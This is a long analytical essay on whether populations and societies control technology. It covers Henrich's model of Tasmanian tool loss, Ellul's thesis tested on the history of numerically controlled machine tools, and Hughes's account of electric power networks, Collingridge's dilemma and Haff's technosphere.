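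Testing Kelly's idea of replaying history would require two groups of people who start out alike and then have no contact. Tasmania comes fairly close. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, over land that the sea flooded between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began to arrive in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

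The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that the Tasmanians had once had some of these things and lost them. At Rocky Cape, the number of stone tools per bone tool rose from three to fifteen between 7,000 and 4,000 years ago, and bone tools then disappeared from the record. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period. Fish bones disappeared at about the same time as bone tools, and European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the thought of eating fish. Henrich thought they had probably lost warm clothing too, since people may have used some of the bone tools to make it.

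Some archaeologists had suggested that the Tasmanians gave these things up for good reasons. Seals may have been a better source of food than fish, for example, and grease on the skin may keep out the cold better than clothes. Henrich replied by comparing the Tasmanians with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place. The Fuegians also hunted seals and greased their skin, but they fished, wore sewn robes and hunted with nets and bows. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools.

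Henrich's own explanation was that Tasmania had too few people to learn from. In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, but a few do better than their teacher through a lucky mistake or a successful experiment. The learners' skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The peak of the curve is α below the teacher's skill, and α is larger for skills that are harder to copy. The spread of the curve, β, measures how much learners differ from each other.

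Because of the long upper tail, the average learner is slightly better than the peak of the curve and ends up α − 0.577β below the teacher. The best of *N* learners will be about β ln *N* above the average, and becomes the teacher of the next generation. Skill rises if the best learner's lead is larger than the loss in copying, so the change in average skill per generation is

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

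Suppose α is 9 and β is 1. With 4,000 learners, average skill falls by about 0.13 per generation, and with 40,000 it rises by about 2.17. The break-even point is about 4,550 learners. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had far fewer. He started with about 4,000 people, excluded children, and counted only one sex because men and women did different work. This left 1,000 learners, or 800 without older people. With 800, this skill would fall by about 1.74 per generation, while an easier one with an α of 5 would rise by about 2.26. Henrich uses this difference to explain how bone tools could disappear while stone tools improved.

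In this model, improvements still come from the few individuals who surpass their teacher. A larger population has more of these people and also preserves what they find. If the model is right, a population can have skills that no member could have worked out alone, so the answer to the question of capacity is yes. But the population doesn't have to be unified, because each learner copies the best hunter or toolmaker for his own benefit and nobody has to know that population size matters. There may also be feedback, as Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009) point out in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, since better technology can support more people, who then invent more.

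### Knots, nets and paper planes

Several teams have tested the effect of group size in the laboratory. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2016 reply to critics, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues count these experiments as strong support for the model. The colleagues include Maxime Derex and Michael Muthukrishna, who ran some of the experiments, so the group is not neutral.

In 2013 Derex and colleagues had groups of different sizes play a computer game in which they could make a simple tool that earned little or a complex one that earned more but often failed. Everyone saw demonstrations of both. Small groups were much more likely than large ones to settle for the simple tool and lose the ability to use the complex one. In 2014 Muthukrishna and colleagues set up chains of ten laboratory generations. In some chains each learner could study one person from the previous generation,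 and in others each could study five. Learners with five teachers got steadily better at an image-editing task, while those with one did not improve. A second experiment started with people trained to tie knots, and learners with one teacher lost the skill faster than those with five.

These groups were tiny compared with any real society, but the model depends on the logarithm of *N*, so going from two people to sixteen should have the same effect as going from 1,000 to 8,000. A more serious worry is that people may not be able to see who is best in a group of 8,000 as they easily can in a group of sixteen.

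Having more examples to copy can hinder improvement, even in small groups. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), chains of participants made paper planes, with each person first seeing one, two or four earlier planes. Those who saw more planes had access to better ones, but flights got longer over the generations only in the chains where each person saw a single plane. An exploratory analysis suggested that the others had too much to remember and copied less selectively. People who worked alone improved about as much as the single-plane chains.

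A chain of learners that beats one beginner may simply have had more time. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) therefore compared chains and groups with people who worked alone for longer or made repeated attempts, in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*. Without such a comparison, an experiment can't show that the group did something its members could not have done alone.

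### Bone points and baskets

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected to Henrich's model soon after it appeared. According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, he argued in part that some small populations have maintained highly complex technologies. Henrich (2006) defended the model in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*. Read answered in *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* that models of this kind plainly contradict what anthropologists know about hunter-gatherers, and that Henrich had not dealt with the problem.

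Other critics suspected that the result depended on the lopsided Gumbel curve. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* examines this idea. With an ordinary bell curve, the best learner's lead grows more slowly as the population grows, so extra people help less.

The broadest attack came from Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They pointed to studies in which people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. If everybody copies only a parent, the size of the population makes no difference to skill. Henrich's side replied that his 2004 paper had already covered this. If learners copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and a parent otherwise, the whole formula is multiplied by *p*:

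Δz̄ = *p*[−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)]

Change becomes slower, but the break-even population stays the same unless *p* is exactly zero, which it probably isn't. Aka boys, from a foraging people in central Africa, learn to hunt elephants from great hunters, and the Aka could hardly have taken up the crossbow if children only ever copied their parents. The reply seems convincing on this point.

Vaesen and colleagues also doubted that a fall in skill must lead people to abandon a tool. Suppose disease kills some of the people in a village, and the survivors catch 90 fish a day with their nets instead of 100. They could practice more, trade with their neighbors or carry on as before, since there are fewer people to feed. Henrich and colleagues answered that the decline is not always so small. If people forget how to make bowstrings, they have no working bows, and what they know about arrows becomes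 useless.

The evidence from Tasmania itself is harder to defend. According to Vaesen and colleagues, the bone point is the only type of artifact that the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. To make one, a person breaks a long bone and rubs the end on something rough. Long after they stopped making bone points, Tasmanians were still weaving baskets, piercing shells for necklaces and building bark canoes, all of which are probably harder. The two sides also disagree about the canoes, which Vaesen's team calls seaworthy and Henrich describes as crude rafts that women sometimes had to pull through cold water while swimming. Henrich himself wrote that the Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed" the boomerangs and nets.

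Henrich and colleagues deferred the Tasmanian case to a separate paper because answering their critics on it would take a detailed review of the evidence. They added that little in the theory depends on this example. That is true, but it leaves the best-known example in doubt. If the Tasmanians mainly gave up a simple tool and kept more complex ones, the model does not explain their losses.

Comparisons between societies have given mixed results. Vaesen's team found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of complex toolkits. Two supported the link with population size, and four found that complexity was linked only to environmental risk. But Collard, one of the critics, had published evidence for the link with population size. In a sample of 40 farming and herding groups, he, Ruttle and colleagues found that larger populations had more tools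 and more complex ones (*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, 2013).

Henrich's side objects that most of these studies used census figures, whereas *N* is the number of people who share information. A band of 50 that regularly meets its neighbors may learn from thousands of people. This objection is reasonable and could also explain how some small groups keep complex technologies. But it makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can answer any counterexample by saying the group had more contacts than the census suggests. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure the contacts before looking at the tools.

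Larger societies also tend to have more specialists. A full-time blacksmith gets more practice than a farmer who forges a hook now and then, so tools may become more complex even though fewer people are learning to make each one. Vaesen's team noted that the supporting studies had not accounted for specialization. This matters for the idea that populations invent, because specialists who divide the work are more like the people who measured the Higgs mass than like Henrich's learners, who all copy the same teacher.

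Archaeologists may also need better measurements of the tools. *The archaeology of climate change* (2025) argues that research on cumulative culture concentrates on how people learn and innovate, and neglects measures of how the artifacts changed.

The 2026 experiment in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* casts doubt on the assumption that learners copy whatever works best. Participants fed nutrients of three colors to nine virtual plants, working in chains of four generations with three people in each generation. The best solution, giving every plant one dose of the cheapest nutrient, was dull. Some participants saw gray flowers, and others saw flowers in various colors, which made certain wasteful solutions more appealing. The appealing solutions tended to persist and held back improvement. The experiment did not vary group size, but extra learners would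 presumably help little if they all liked the same bad solution.

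## Ellul's thesis that technology directs itself, tested on automatic machine tools

Jacques Ellul (1954), in *The Technological Society*, thought that modern societies had almost stopped choosing appealing methods over efficient ones. In his view, they adopt the most efficient method in every part of life so consistently that technology in effect directs itself. If he was right, societies have largely lost even collective control over technology.

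### From the one best means to autonomy

Ellul's subject is technique, which covers much more than machinery. Someone picking fruit has a method for climbing the tree and telling ripe fruit from unripe, and Ellul calls this a technical operation. Modern technique begins when people deliberately compare such methods to find the one best means, whether they are shaving or planning the Normandy landings. His full definition, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Technological Society*, includes all rationally chosen methods that are absolutely efficient for their stage of development, so an inefficient method doesn't count as technique.

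Ellul's argument starts with automatism. Once people have measured two methods, he says, they have no more choice between them than they have about whether 4 is greater than 3. They only record which method did better, and a machine could do that.

The comparison with numbers works if there is a single scale. Suppose one method makes a part in ten minutes for $8 and another makes it in six minutes for $12. Which is more efficient depends on whether the customer is in a hurry, and calculation can't decide that. Ellul half admits this when he says that people who give up an excellent method have found it less efficient "from another point of view". The choice of method then depends on which point of view people choose.

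Ellul also reports facts that seem to contradict his thesis. Capitalist firms bought the patents on new machines and never used them, and in 1933 buyers acquired machines at England's largest glass factory and destroyed them. Ellul took this to mean that automatism would eventually crush capitalism. More than seventy years later, capitalism still exists and firms still own patents they don't use.

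Automatism is more convincing where people compete. An army or a politician relying on tradition and flair will often lose to one that uses technique, so rivals must adopt it or risk defeat, whether or not they admire efficiency. The political scientist Allan Dafoe has since defended a version of technological determinism that rests on military and economic competition.

Ellul calls the growth of technique self-augmentation. He argues that progress comes from thousands of people each adding a small improvement, like workers who put ideas in a factory's suggestion box, and no longer depends on a genius like Newton. When enough improvements have accumulated, almost anyone who works on the next problem will solve it. He noted that the number of scientists and technicians had doubled every decade for a century and a half. Those fifteen doublings multiplied the number by about 33,000, and another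 fifteen would turn a million scientists into 33 billion, so this trend had to end.

Ellul then states two laws. Within a given civilization, technical progress is irreversible, and it tends to be geometric because techniques combine with one another. Possible combinations do multiply faster than techniques, since ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190. But most pairs are useless, and we can only find out by observation how many are worth having. The law of irreversibility is hard to test because Ellul applied it only to technique as a whole, so no single abandoned machine can count against it. For example, the law isn't contradicted by the fact that airlines gave up supersonic passenger flights in 2003 and went back to slower planes.

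Ellul's account of how techniques link together is the most historical part of the book. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, which created a shortage of yarn. The spinning jenny then produced more yarn than weavers could use, and Cartwright's power loom used up the surplus. Ellul continues the chain through factories, banks, railways, big cities, mass amusements and the police to propaganda, and says that each link made the next one necessary. The textile links are a fair summary of events, but Ellul adds the claim that they were necessary. A shortage of yarn could also have led to imports or slower weaving.

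Ellul concludes that technique is autonomous, meaning that neither politics nor morality governs it. If a state interferes with technique for sentimental or theoretical reasons, he says, the effect will be negative or nil. If it interferes for reasons of political technique, one technique has combined with another. He says there is no other possibility, and his terms allow none, because he classes every successful intervention as technique in advance. A law against some machine would therefore confirm his view whether it worked or failed.

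Ellul often writes as if technique wanted things, but his theory doesn't make it an agent, because he says its evolution is purely causal and has no goal. So even a reader who accepts the whole book should answer no to the question of unity.

### Adjusting the ends to fit the means

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner looked for a version of Ellul's thesis that could survive these objections. He pointed out that nobody, including Ellul, had claimed that technology was completely cut off from human wants. As he put it, there is a driver at the wheel, but the relation between driver and car is less simple than people expect.

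Winner thought that large technical systems often reverse the usual order of choosing a goal and then a tool. He called this reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". One of his examples is the College Board's entrance examinations. Schools wanted students to write well, among other things, but the computers that scored the tests could only read pencil marks in squares. Many students spent much of their last year practicing for this kind of test. An official of the testing organization said teachers had warned that schools would not value writing if the tests didn't require it.

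The College Board added an essay to the SAT in 2005 and largely dropped it in 2021, so the people who ran the test could change it. But after the essay was added, many schools taught students to write whatever kind of essay the scorers rewarded.

Ellul gives a similar example from the historian Sigfried Giedion. Machines handled ordinary bread dough badly, so manufacturers tried to change the bread, and mechanized baking succeeded only once people's taste had changed too.

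Reverse adaptation is easier to test than autonomy because we can record what people want before an instrument arrives and check whether they want something else afterwards. Such a change isn't always a sign of lost control, though. People also take up photography because their phone has a camera, and are glad they did.

Winner also thought that large systems come to control the markets and regulators that are supposed to control them, as railroads and oil companies had. This is close to what the historian Thomas Hughes called technological momentum. Winner writes of a system "deciding" to do this, but he counts the people who run a system as part of it. The railroad directors' ordinary wish for friendly regulators is enough to explain their lobbying.

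Ten years earlier, the economist Robert Heilbroner had asked the narrower question of whether inventions come in a fixed order. In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) thought that they do, and that no society could reach the steam mill without first passing through the age of the hand mill. He gave three reasons. Multiple discovery suggests that inventors work along a common frontier. Technology makes no great leaps; for example, nobody in 1700 was trying to get power from the atom. And many scientists would be willing to predict the general capabilities of technology twenty-five or even fifty years ahead.

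None of these grounds is very strong, as he knew. Price's model of blindfolded apple pickers produces plenty of simultaneous discoveries without any fixed order. Most advances look gradual in retrospect, when we already know which steps mattered. And scientists may be willing to make predictions that turn out to be wrong.

Heilbroner had better support in two constraints behind the pattern. People can't apply knowledge they don't have or build what their workshops can't make. James Watt understood his steam engine well enough, but he and his partner Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder. Steam power on an industrial scale wasn't possible until people could work metal accurately.

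These constraints rule out some sequences but leave more than one path possible. Heilbroner himself noted that manufacturing with interchangeable parts failed to take root in France and England but succeeded in America, mainly because the government supported it and labor was expensive. He recommended a "soft determinism", in which machines reflect social relations as well as shape them. On his view, automatic machinery would eventually follow hand-guided machinery, but this doesn't settle what kind of automatic machinery it would be or who would run it.

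### Two ways to automate a machine tool

The historian David Noble studied a case in which engineers developed two kinds of automatic machine tool within a few years of each other. A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, shapes a part by cutting metal away from a block. Factories use machine tools to make all other machines, including more machine tools. In the 1940s a skilled machinist guided the cutter with cranks and levers, and judged the work by hand, eye and ear.

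Noble (1979), in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, explains why machine tools were hard to automate. A car factory can build a machine that does one job automatically because it needs a huge number of identical parts. Machine tools mostly produce small batches, so an automatic one has to switch easily from one part to the next. Engineers could adapt the motors and controls from wartime gun-aiming equipment, but getting the instructions onto a tape was harder.

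By 1947, General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms had developed a way to automate machine tools, called record-playback. A machinist made the first part in the usual way while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing back the tape then produced identical parts. Because the recorded movements reflected the machinist's judgment about where and how to cut, the method still relied on the machinist's skill but applied it to many parts.

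Numerical control started from the engineer's drawing instead. A programmer described the part mathematically, worked out the cutter's path along up to five axes, and split it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. Curves take many instructions. If a cutter follows a curve of radius *R* in straight lines and may stray from it by at most *e*, each line can be about √(8*Re*) long. For a circle with a radius of 100 millimeters and an allowed error of 0.01 millimeters, each line can be about 2.8 millimeters long, so the cutter needs about 220 moves to go around once. No machinist had to make a first part, and in principle the person at the machine had little to do except load the metal and watch.

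The idea came from John Parsons, a manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades in Michigan. He sold it to the US Air Force in 1949 and passed most of the research on to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had a milling machine working in 1952. The Air Force was interested because its new aircraft needed wing sections with complicated shapes. Industry had so little interest that by 1953 only one machine-tool builder, Giddings and Lewis, cared enough to invest its own money.

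In 1955 the supporters of numerical control got the Air Force to switch its budget for stockpiling machine tools from tracer-controlled machines, which follow a template, to numerically controlled ones. The only complete numerically controlled machine was then in the MIT laboratory. The Air Force paid to buy, install and maintain more than a hundred of the new machines in its contractors' factories, and paid the contractors to learn how to use them. Noble estimates that the military spent at least $62 million on the technology between 1949 and 1959.

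Noble draws two conclusions about efficiency. First, the builders were competing to meet the Air Force's performance requirements at its expense, so they had no incentive to make a machine that an ordinary workshop could afford. Small firms made up 83 percent of the metalworking industry in 1971 and were still struggling with the cost. Second, managers wanted numerical control partly because it took skill, and control over skill, away from the shop floor. He thinks they were prepared to pay for this even when the new equipment cost as much as the problem it solved.

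The choice of a programming language is clearer evidence than the choice of machine. Several aircraft companies had written their own languages, which were fairly simple, proven and suited to the work. The Air Force wanted one standard so that it could move production between plants, for example after an enemy attack. It backed APT (Automatically Programmed Tools), developed at MIT. APT was more flexible, but it needed bigger computers and more skilled programmers, and it was unreliable for a long time. People in the plants resisted it, but senior managers imposed it because the Air Force's contracts covered the companies' costs and added a profit.

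This is hard to reconcile with automatism. The people who had used the older languages preferred them, but their preference did not prevail. Ellul might say that APT was the efficient choice for mobilizing a whole industry, and perhaps it was. But then the plants and the Air Force were judging efficiency by different standards, and the Air Force's standard prevailed because the Air Force had the money.

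Noble proves less about the machines themselves. Record-playback repeated a machinist's recorded movements, so it couldn't make a cut that no machinist could make, and some of the new aircraft parts were extremely difficult to cut by hand. A design change could mean making the first part again. The method also had technical faults in its early years, which more money might or might not have fixed. Nobody ran a fair comparison, so we don't know which method would have been cheaper for an ordinary workshop, but Noble does establish that numerical control won before anybody could have known.

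The episode also shows fairly clearly that the Air Force could redirect the industry, which it did by changing a specification in a budget. Parsons could not have done so alone, since he needed the Air Force's money and MIT's engineers.

### Who writes the program

A determinist can reply that automation would have come anyway. Even if the Air Force had never heard of Parsons, cheap computers would have reached the lathe in the 1970s, and factories all over the world would still be using computer-controlled tools today. That is enough for Heilbroner's argument, which seems right as a claim about general direction.

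The timing still depended on who was paying. In Britain, three electronics firms and a traditional machine-tool maker started work on automatic controllers in the mid-1950s, but the market they expected did not appear and all the early projects failed (Hamilton, 1997). A delay of fifteen or twenty years is half a machinist's career, so timing matters even if the delay may seem trivial on the scale of history.

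How later machines affected machinists is a separate question. Noble expanded his essay into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984), which attacked the idea that technology has a life of its own. The Society for the History of Technology recalls that it had a "distinctly polarized reception". Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Ann Arbor, and James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, argued on the letters page of the New York Review of Books. Kuttner accepted that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting. But he wrote that these firms had fewer than 10 percent of the numerically controlled machines in use, and that most of the rest were in job shops, which make small batches to order. In job shops he saw the opposite of deskilling. Fallows admired the book's history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers.

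Kuttner was an employer describing his own trade, so his account may be rosy, but it fits what happened to the equipment. From the 1970s manufacturers put small computers into the machines, so an operator could correct or write a program while standing at the lathe. Japanese companies sold cheaper models that small workshops could afford. Norwegian unions had bargained for a say over new technology, and at a state-owned arms factory in Kongsberg, machinists routinely edited the programs. The same kind of machine could therefore be used with quite different divisions of labor.

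Noble's theory allows for Kuttner's job shops. He held that social relations shape a production technology twice, first when managers and engineers design it and again when workers and managers struggle over its use. The job shops count against the gloomier passages of Noble's book, but not against the claim that efficiency alone didn't determine how the technology developed.

Recording a worker's movements was technically workable. Manufacturers later sold painting robots that a skilled painter taught by guiding the spray gun through the job once. Painting tolerates much larger errors than machining a wing section, though, so the robots don't prove that General Electric's lathe would have succeeded.

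### Bicycles and boilers

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made a more general argument in 1984, using the bicycle. The usual bicycle of the 1870s had an enormous front wheel, and the rider sat on top of it. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and rather dangerous. Many women and older men feared it would throw them on their heads. The two groups disagreed about what they wanted from a bicycle, not about any measurement, so there was no fact about which design was best until one group's wishes prevailed or some design satisfied both.

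The air-filled tire went through a similar change. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration, which didn't bother racing cyclists, so they found it ridiculous. Then riders with air tires started winning races, and soon all the racers wanted them. Ellul could fairly cite this last step as an example of automatism, since once cyclists were judging the tire by its speed, its adoption followed more or less automatically. But no calculation had led them to judge it that way.

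The philosopher Andrew Feenberg drew a political conclusion from studies of this sort. He argued that if several designs would work and the choice between them depends on the interests of whoever is choosing, then workers, patients and neighbors can reasonably ask to take part. He called this democratic rationalization. One of his examples is the steamboat boiler. Explosions killed or injured thousands of Americans in the first half of the nineteenth century, but Congress hesitated to interfere with the owners' business and didn't impose effective safety rules until 1852. Engineers today regard safety as part of what makes a boiler good, not as a sacrifice of efficiency.

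Another example is Minitel, a system of terminals that the French telephone service began handing out in the early 1980s so people could look up information. Users turned it into a way to message strangers, and the service adapted to them.

The boiler law is a good counterexample to Ellul's claim that a state acting on moral grounds will achieve nothing. But Feenberg's cases are favorable to democratic design, because a country with safe boilers loses little to one with dangerous boilers. Democratic design would be harder where rivals gain an advantage by ignoring it. It also requires that the people affected can influence the decision before it is made, and the machinists of 1955 had no say in the Air Force's budget.

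### What Ellul denied

Ellul allowed that people could resist. In a foreword to the 1964 American edition, he rejected the word "fatalism" and called his forecast a matter of probability. It would come true if each person went on seeking only to adapt and succeed in a technological civilization, unless there was a general war, God intervened, or enough people saw the threat to their personal and spiritual life and decided to assert their freedom.

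So Ellul's denial of control applies only to people who accept efficiency as their standard. This makes the thesis close to a tautology, since people who always take the most efficient method will never take another. It becomes a substantive claim about the world only with the additions that nearly everybody has accepted the standard and that those who refuse it will lose. The first addition seems exaggerated, since the aircraft managers who imposed APT were thinking of their contracts and the Norwegian unions were thinking of their members' jobs. The second depends on how much competition there is, so it may be true of weapons but not of boilers.

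The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in 1990 that an account based on people's norms shouldn't count as technological determinism, because it attributes the outcome to those norms and people could hold different ones. This seems right as a classification, and it makes Ellul's thesis more plausible and less alarming.

In *Confronting the Technological Society*, Matlack (2014) returned to Ellul's *The Technological Society* sixty years after it appeared. He describes Ellul's worry as being that technique both threatens freedom and suppresses the conditions in which people could find a way out. He also recalls that an early reader, the Jesuit scholar Walter Ong, agreed with much of Ellul's argument but complained that Ellul had made technology into a Frankenstein's monster.

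The sociologist Sally Wyatt observed in 2008 that most of her colleagues had given up technological determinism, while managers and politicians still used it, often to present a decision as something nobody had chosen. Noble's account of machine tools fits her observation. A machinist in the 1960s might have heard that progress had made his skill unnecessary, although someone had decided to fund that progress.

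Ellul would probably have seen the boiler law as another advance of technique, because it relied on pressure tests, inspectors and licenses. He would have been partly right, since people seldom redirect one technique without using another. But people did redirect the use of boilers through the law, and fewer passengers died.

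## Electric power networks: how a system becomes hard to redirect

An electric power network is hard to change one piece at a time because its generators, wires, motors and lamps have to work together. A steamboat with a safer boiler, by contrast, could use the same rivers and docks. In *Networks of Power* (1983), the historian Thomas Hughes compared how electric power networks grew in Chicago, Berlin and London between the 1880s and about 1930. Although the three cities began with much the same equipment, they ended up with very different systems.

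### Chicago, Berlin and London

Samuel Insull, who had been Thomas Edison's secretary, became president of the Chicago Edison company in 1892. Insull later recalled perhaps 30 rivals, Hughes counted just over 20, and another writer estimated that the city had 45 electric companies, according to Political Capitalism's *Edison to Enron*. Insull bought up the rivals, and by 1907 a single company, Commonwealth Edison, supplied nearly the whole city.

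In Berlin, one private company supplied electricity to most of the city under a contract with the city government. The city took a share of the revenue and kept the right to buy the company, which it exercised in 1915.

London had dozens of utilities, some owned by companies and others by local councils, and many used voltages and frequencies that did not match their neighbors'. Engineers there knew how to build on a large scale. By 1891 Sebastian de Ferranti's power station at Deptford was sending current into central London at 10,000 volts. But an act of 1882 had given local authorities the right to buy out an electric company after 21 years, which frightened investors until Parliament doubled the period. Councils with their own power stations did not want to give them up, and in 1905 a bill for bulk supply to the whole of London failed in Parliament.

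Hughes subtitled his chapter on Chicago "The Dominance of Technology" and his chapter on London "The Primacy of Politics". The subtitles slightly overstate the contrast, since Chicago had as much politics as London. Its politics suited Insull, but he still needed the city council's permission to lay his cables, and he campaigned for Illinois to regulate his industry. Three cities are also a small sample, and London differed from Chicago in other ways, including a well-established gas industry. Still, the comparison is good evidence that the technology alone did not determine the size of the utilities or who owned them.

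### Load factor and reverse salients

Hughes called people like Insull system builders. In *The System Must Be First*, a chapter of his later book *American Genesis*, he says their systems included dams, control centers, banks and brokerage houses as well as machinery. Some system builders wanted money or power, but Hughes thought they all had a drive to centralize and expand.

Insull also had an economic reason to expand. Most of the cost of electricity came from the equipment, which costs the same whether it is running or idle. Engineers measure how well a utility uses its equipment by the load factor:

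load factor = average load / peak load

Suppose a utility has 1,000 kilowatts of generators that cost $120 a day in interest and upkeep. If its only customers are theaters that use all 1,000 kilowatts for four hours every evening, it sells 4,000 kilowatt-hours a day. The load factor is about 17 percent, and the equipment costs 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If a streetcar company also uses 1,000 kilowatts for eight hours during the day, the same generators produce 12,000 kilowatt-hours a day. The load factor rises to 50 percent, and the equipment cost falls to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Separate utilities for the theaters and the streetcars would need twice as many generators.

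Insull therefore kept cutting prices to attract new customers. He liked to show audiences charts showing that London had high prices, large profit margins and low sales, while Chicago had the reverse. German utilities were more interested in factories than in households.

A growing system usually has a part that lags behind and holds back the rest. Hughes called this a reverse salient, after the military term for a lagging section of an advancing front. In Edison's early systems it was the short range of low-voltage direct current, which could travel only about a mile before the copper became too expensive. The heat lost in a wire is proportional to the square of the current. Sending the same power at ten times the voltage needs a tenth of the current, so the loss in the same wire falls to a hundredth. But lamps needed a low voltage, and there was no cheap way to change the voltage of direct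 current.

Transformers could change the voltage of alternating current, so engineers who failed to correct the fault in Edison's direct-current system built a rival system. The two kinds of network competed for some years, until converters allowed utilities to connect them. Reverse salients, the parts of a system that lag behind the rest, also help explain multiple discovery, because many inventors can see the same lagging part. Galileo Ferraris in Turin and Nikola Tesla in New York both published designs for an alternating-current motor in 1888.

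### Why a large system is hard to turn

Hughes thought that society shapes a young technical system more easily than an old one, and that an old system does more to shape society. He called the growing resistance to change technological momentum. Part of this resistance comes from money already spent. Suppose an old power station produces electricity for 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting construction, while a new kind of station would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour to run and another 2 cents to build. A company with no station might well choose the new kind, but the owner of the old station will keep it, because running it costs 3 cents per kilowatt-hour and replacing it would cost 4.

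Skills have a similar effect. Hughes's first example was a German chemical company whose engineers had learned to make ammonia at very high pressure. After the First World War, their experience and equipment suited few other purposes, and they used them to make wood alcohol and then gasoline from coal. The gasoline was too expensive to compete with oil, and in 1933 the company accepted a price guarantee from Hitler's government. Hughes thought the company's commitment to the process had helped draw it into this alliance with the government.

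Institutions also adapt to a system. Engineering schools train people to run it. Regulators who set prices to let a company earn a return on its power stations are unlikely to welcome a plan to scrap them. *Momentum*, an essay on the concept, adds that large systems tend to absorb parts of their surroundings, as when a company buys its suppliers or tries to control its workers' union.

A system with momentum is not autonomous, because a large enough force can still redirect it, as Insull's career shows. His holding companies, which controlled utilities in many states through layers of borrowed money, collapsed in 1932. Three years later Congress passed a law that broke up most holding companies of this kind. The power stations kept running, but the network's momentum did not protect Insull or his form of ownership. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting,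 adds later phases to Hughes's account for a similar reason, since systems that have gained momentum can still change or shrink.

### The grid that Parliament ordered

Britain had about 600 independent power stations by the First World War, when the demands of war industry exposed how badly they worked together. The textbook *Electric Wiring Domestic* recounts that several committees looked into the problem, but little happened until 1926, when the Electricity (Supply) Act set up a Central Electricity Board. The plan was to connect 126 of the largest and most efficient stations by high-voltage lines. The stations kept their owners, but the Board directed how they ran, bought their electricity and sold it to the local utilities.

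The Board began work in 1927, and the last tower of the main network went up in September 1933, according to Wonders of World Engineering. The network had 4,075 miles of transmission lines. The Board imposed a single frequency of 50 cycles per second. The area around Newcastle, which had one of the best systems in the country, had used 40, so its generators and many of its customers' motors had to change.

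The act is strong evidence of collective control. Hundreds of utilities had money, staff and local pride invested in the old arrangement, and Parliament overrode them within a few years. But Parliament was pushing them toward the large connected system that load factors already favored. Ellul could have said that Britain was just slow to adopt the more efficient technique. The episode shows that a state can overcome the momentum of small utilities, but not that it could as easily have made Insull's Chicago go back to twenty companies.

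Parliament left the small utilities in charge of local distribution until it nationalized the industry in 1948. The new board for southeastern England had to absorb the systems of 23 local authorities, two boards and 25 companies. The old utilities' territories influenced the new board's boundaries, which distribution companies in the region still use.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its effects to say what they should change. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so entangled with the rest of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

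In 1882 Parliament could have written almost any rules it liked for London's electricity supply, because there was hardly any industry to object. It wanted to prevent private monopolies, which was reasonable after its experience with gas and water companies, but it could not foresee that large systems would be much cheaper. By the 1920s this was clear, but changing to large systems meant replacing working machinery all over the country.

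The dilemma is a matter of degree, since the act of 1926 worked, although it was late and costly. Collingridge concluded that people should prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick to notice and cheap to correct, rather than rely on better forecasts. But keeping several options open usually means giving up some of the savings that made Insull's single large system attractive.

### Haff's technosphere

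Peter Haff, a geologist at Duke University, extended this kind of argument to the whole planet. He uses the word "technosphere" for the world's large technical systems together with the people, farms, banks and governments that belong to them. In *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, Haff (2014) claims that the technosphere runs largely by its own dynamics, which he sums up in six rules.

Four of the rules are about scale. The rule of inaccessibility is that large parts of the technosphere cannot directly influence the people in them. A power company, for instance, reaches an employee only through a supervisor or a payslip. The rule of impotence is that most people cannot significantly influence a large technical system. The rule of reciprocity is that people can interact directly only with things of about their own size, such as a light switch or another person. The rule of control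 is that nobody can control a technical system that has more kinds of behavior than they do.

The other two rules describe an exchange. The rule of performance is that most people must do some of the work that keeps the technosphere running. The rule of provision is that the technosphere must provide an environment in which most people can survive and do this work.

The rule of control has the most theory behind it. It resembles a result that the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby published in the 1950s. Suppose *D* different things can go wrong with a machine and its operator has *R* possible responses. If the same response to different faults always leads to different results, the operator cannot reduce the number of possible results below *D*/*R*. With 12 faults and 3 responses, at least 4 different results remain possible.

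Ashby's reasoning is sound, but it gives Haff's argument only limited support. Twenty operators in a control room with automatic equipment can respond in many more ways than one person can. Stopping a machine also takes fewer responses than steering it. A power station that has shut down produces no electricity, whatever was wrong with it, so different faults no longer lead to different results.

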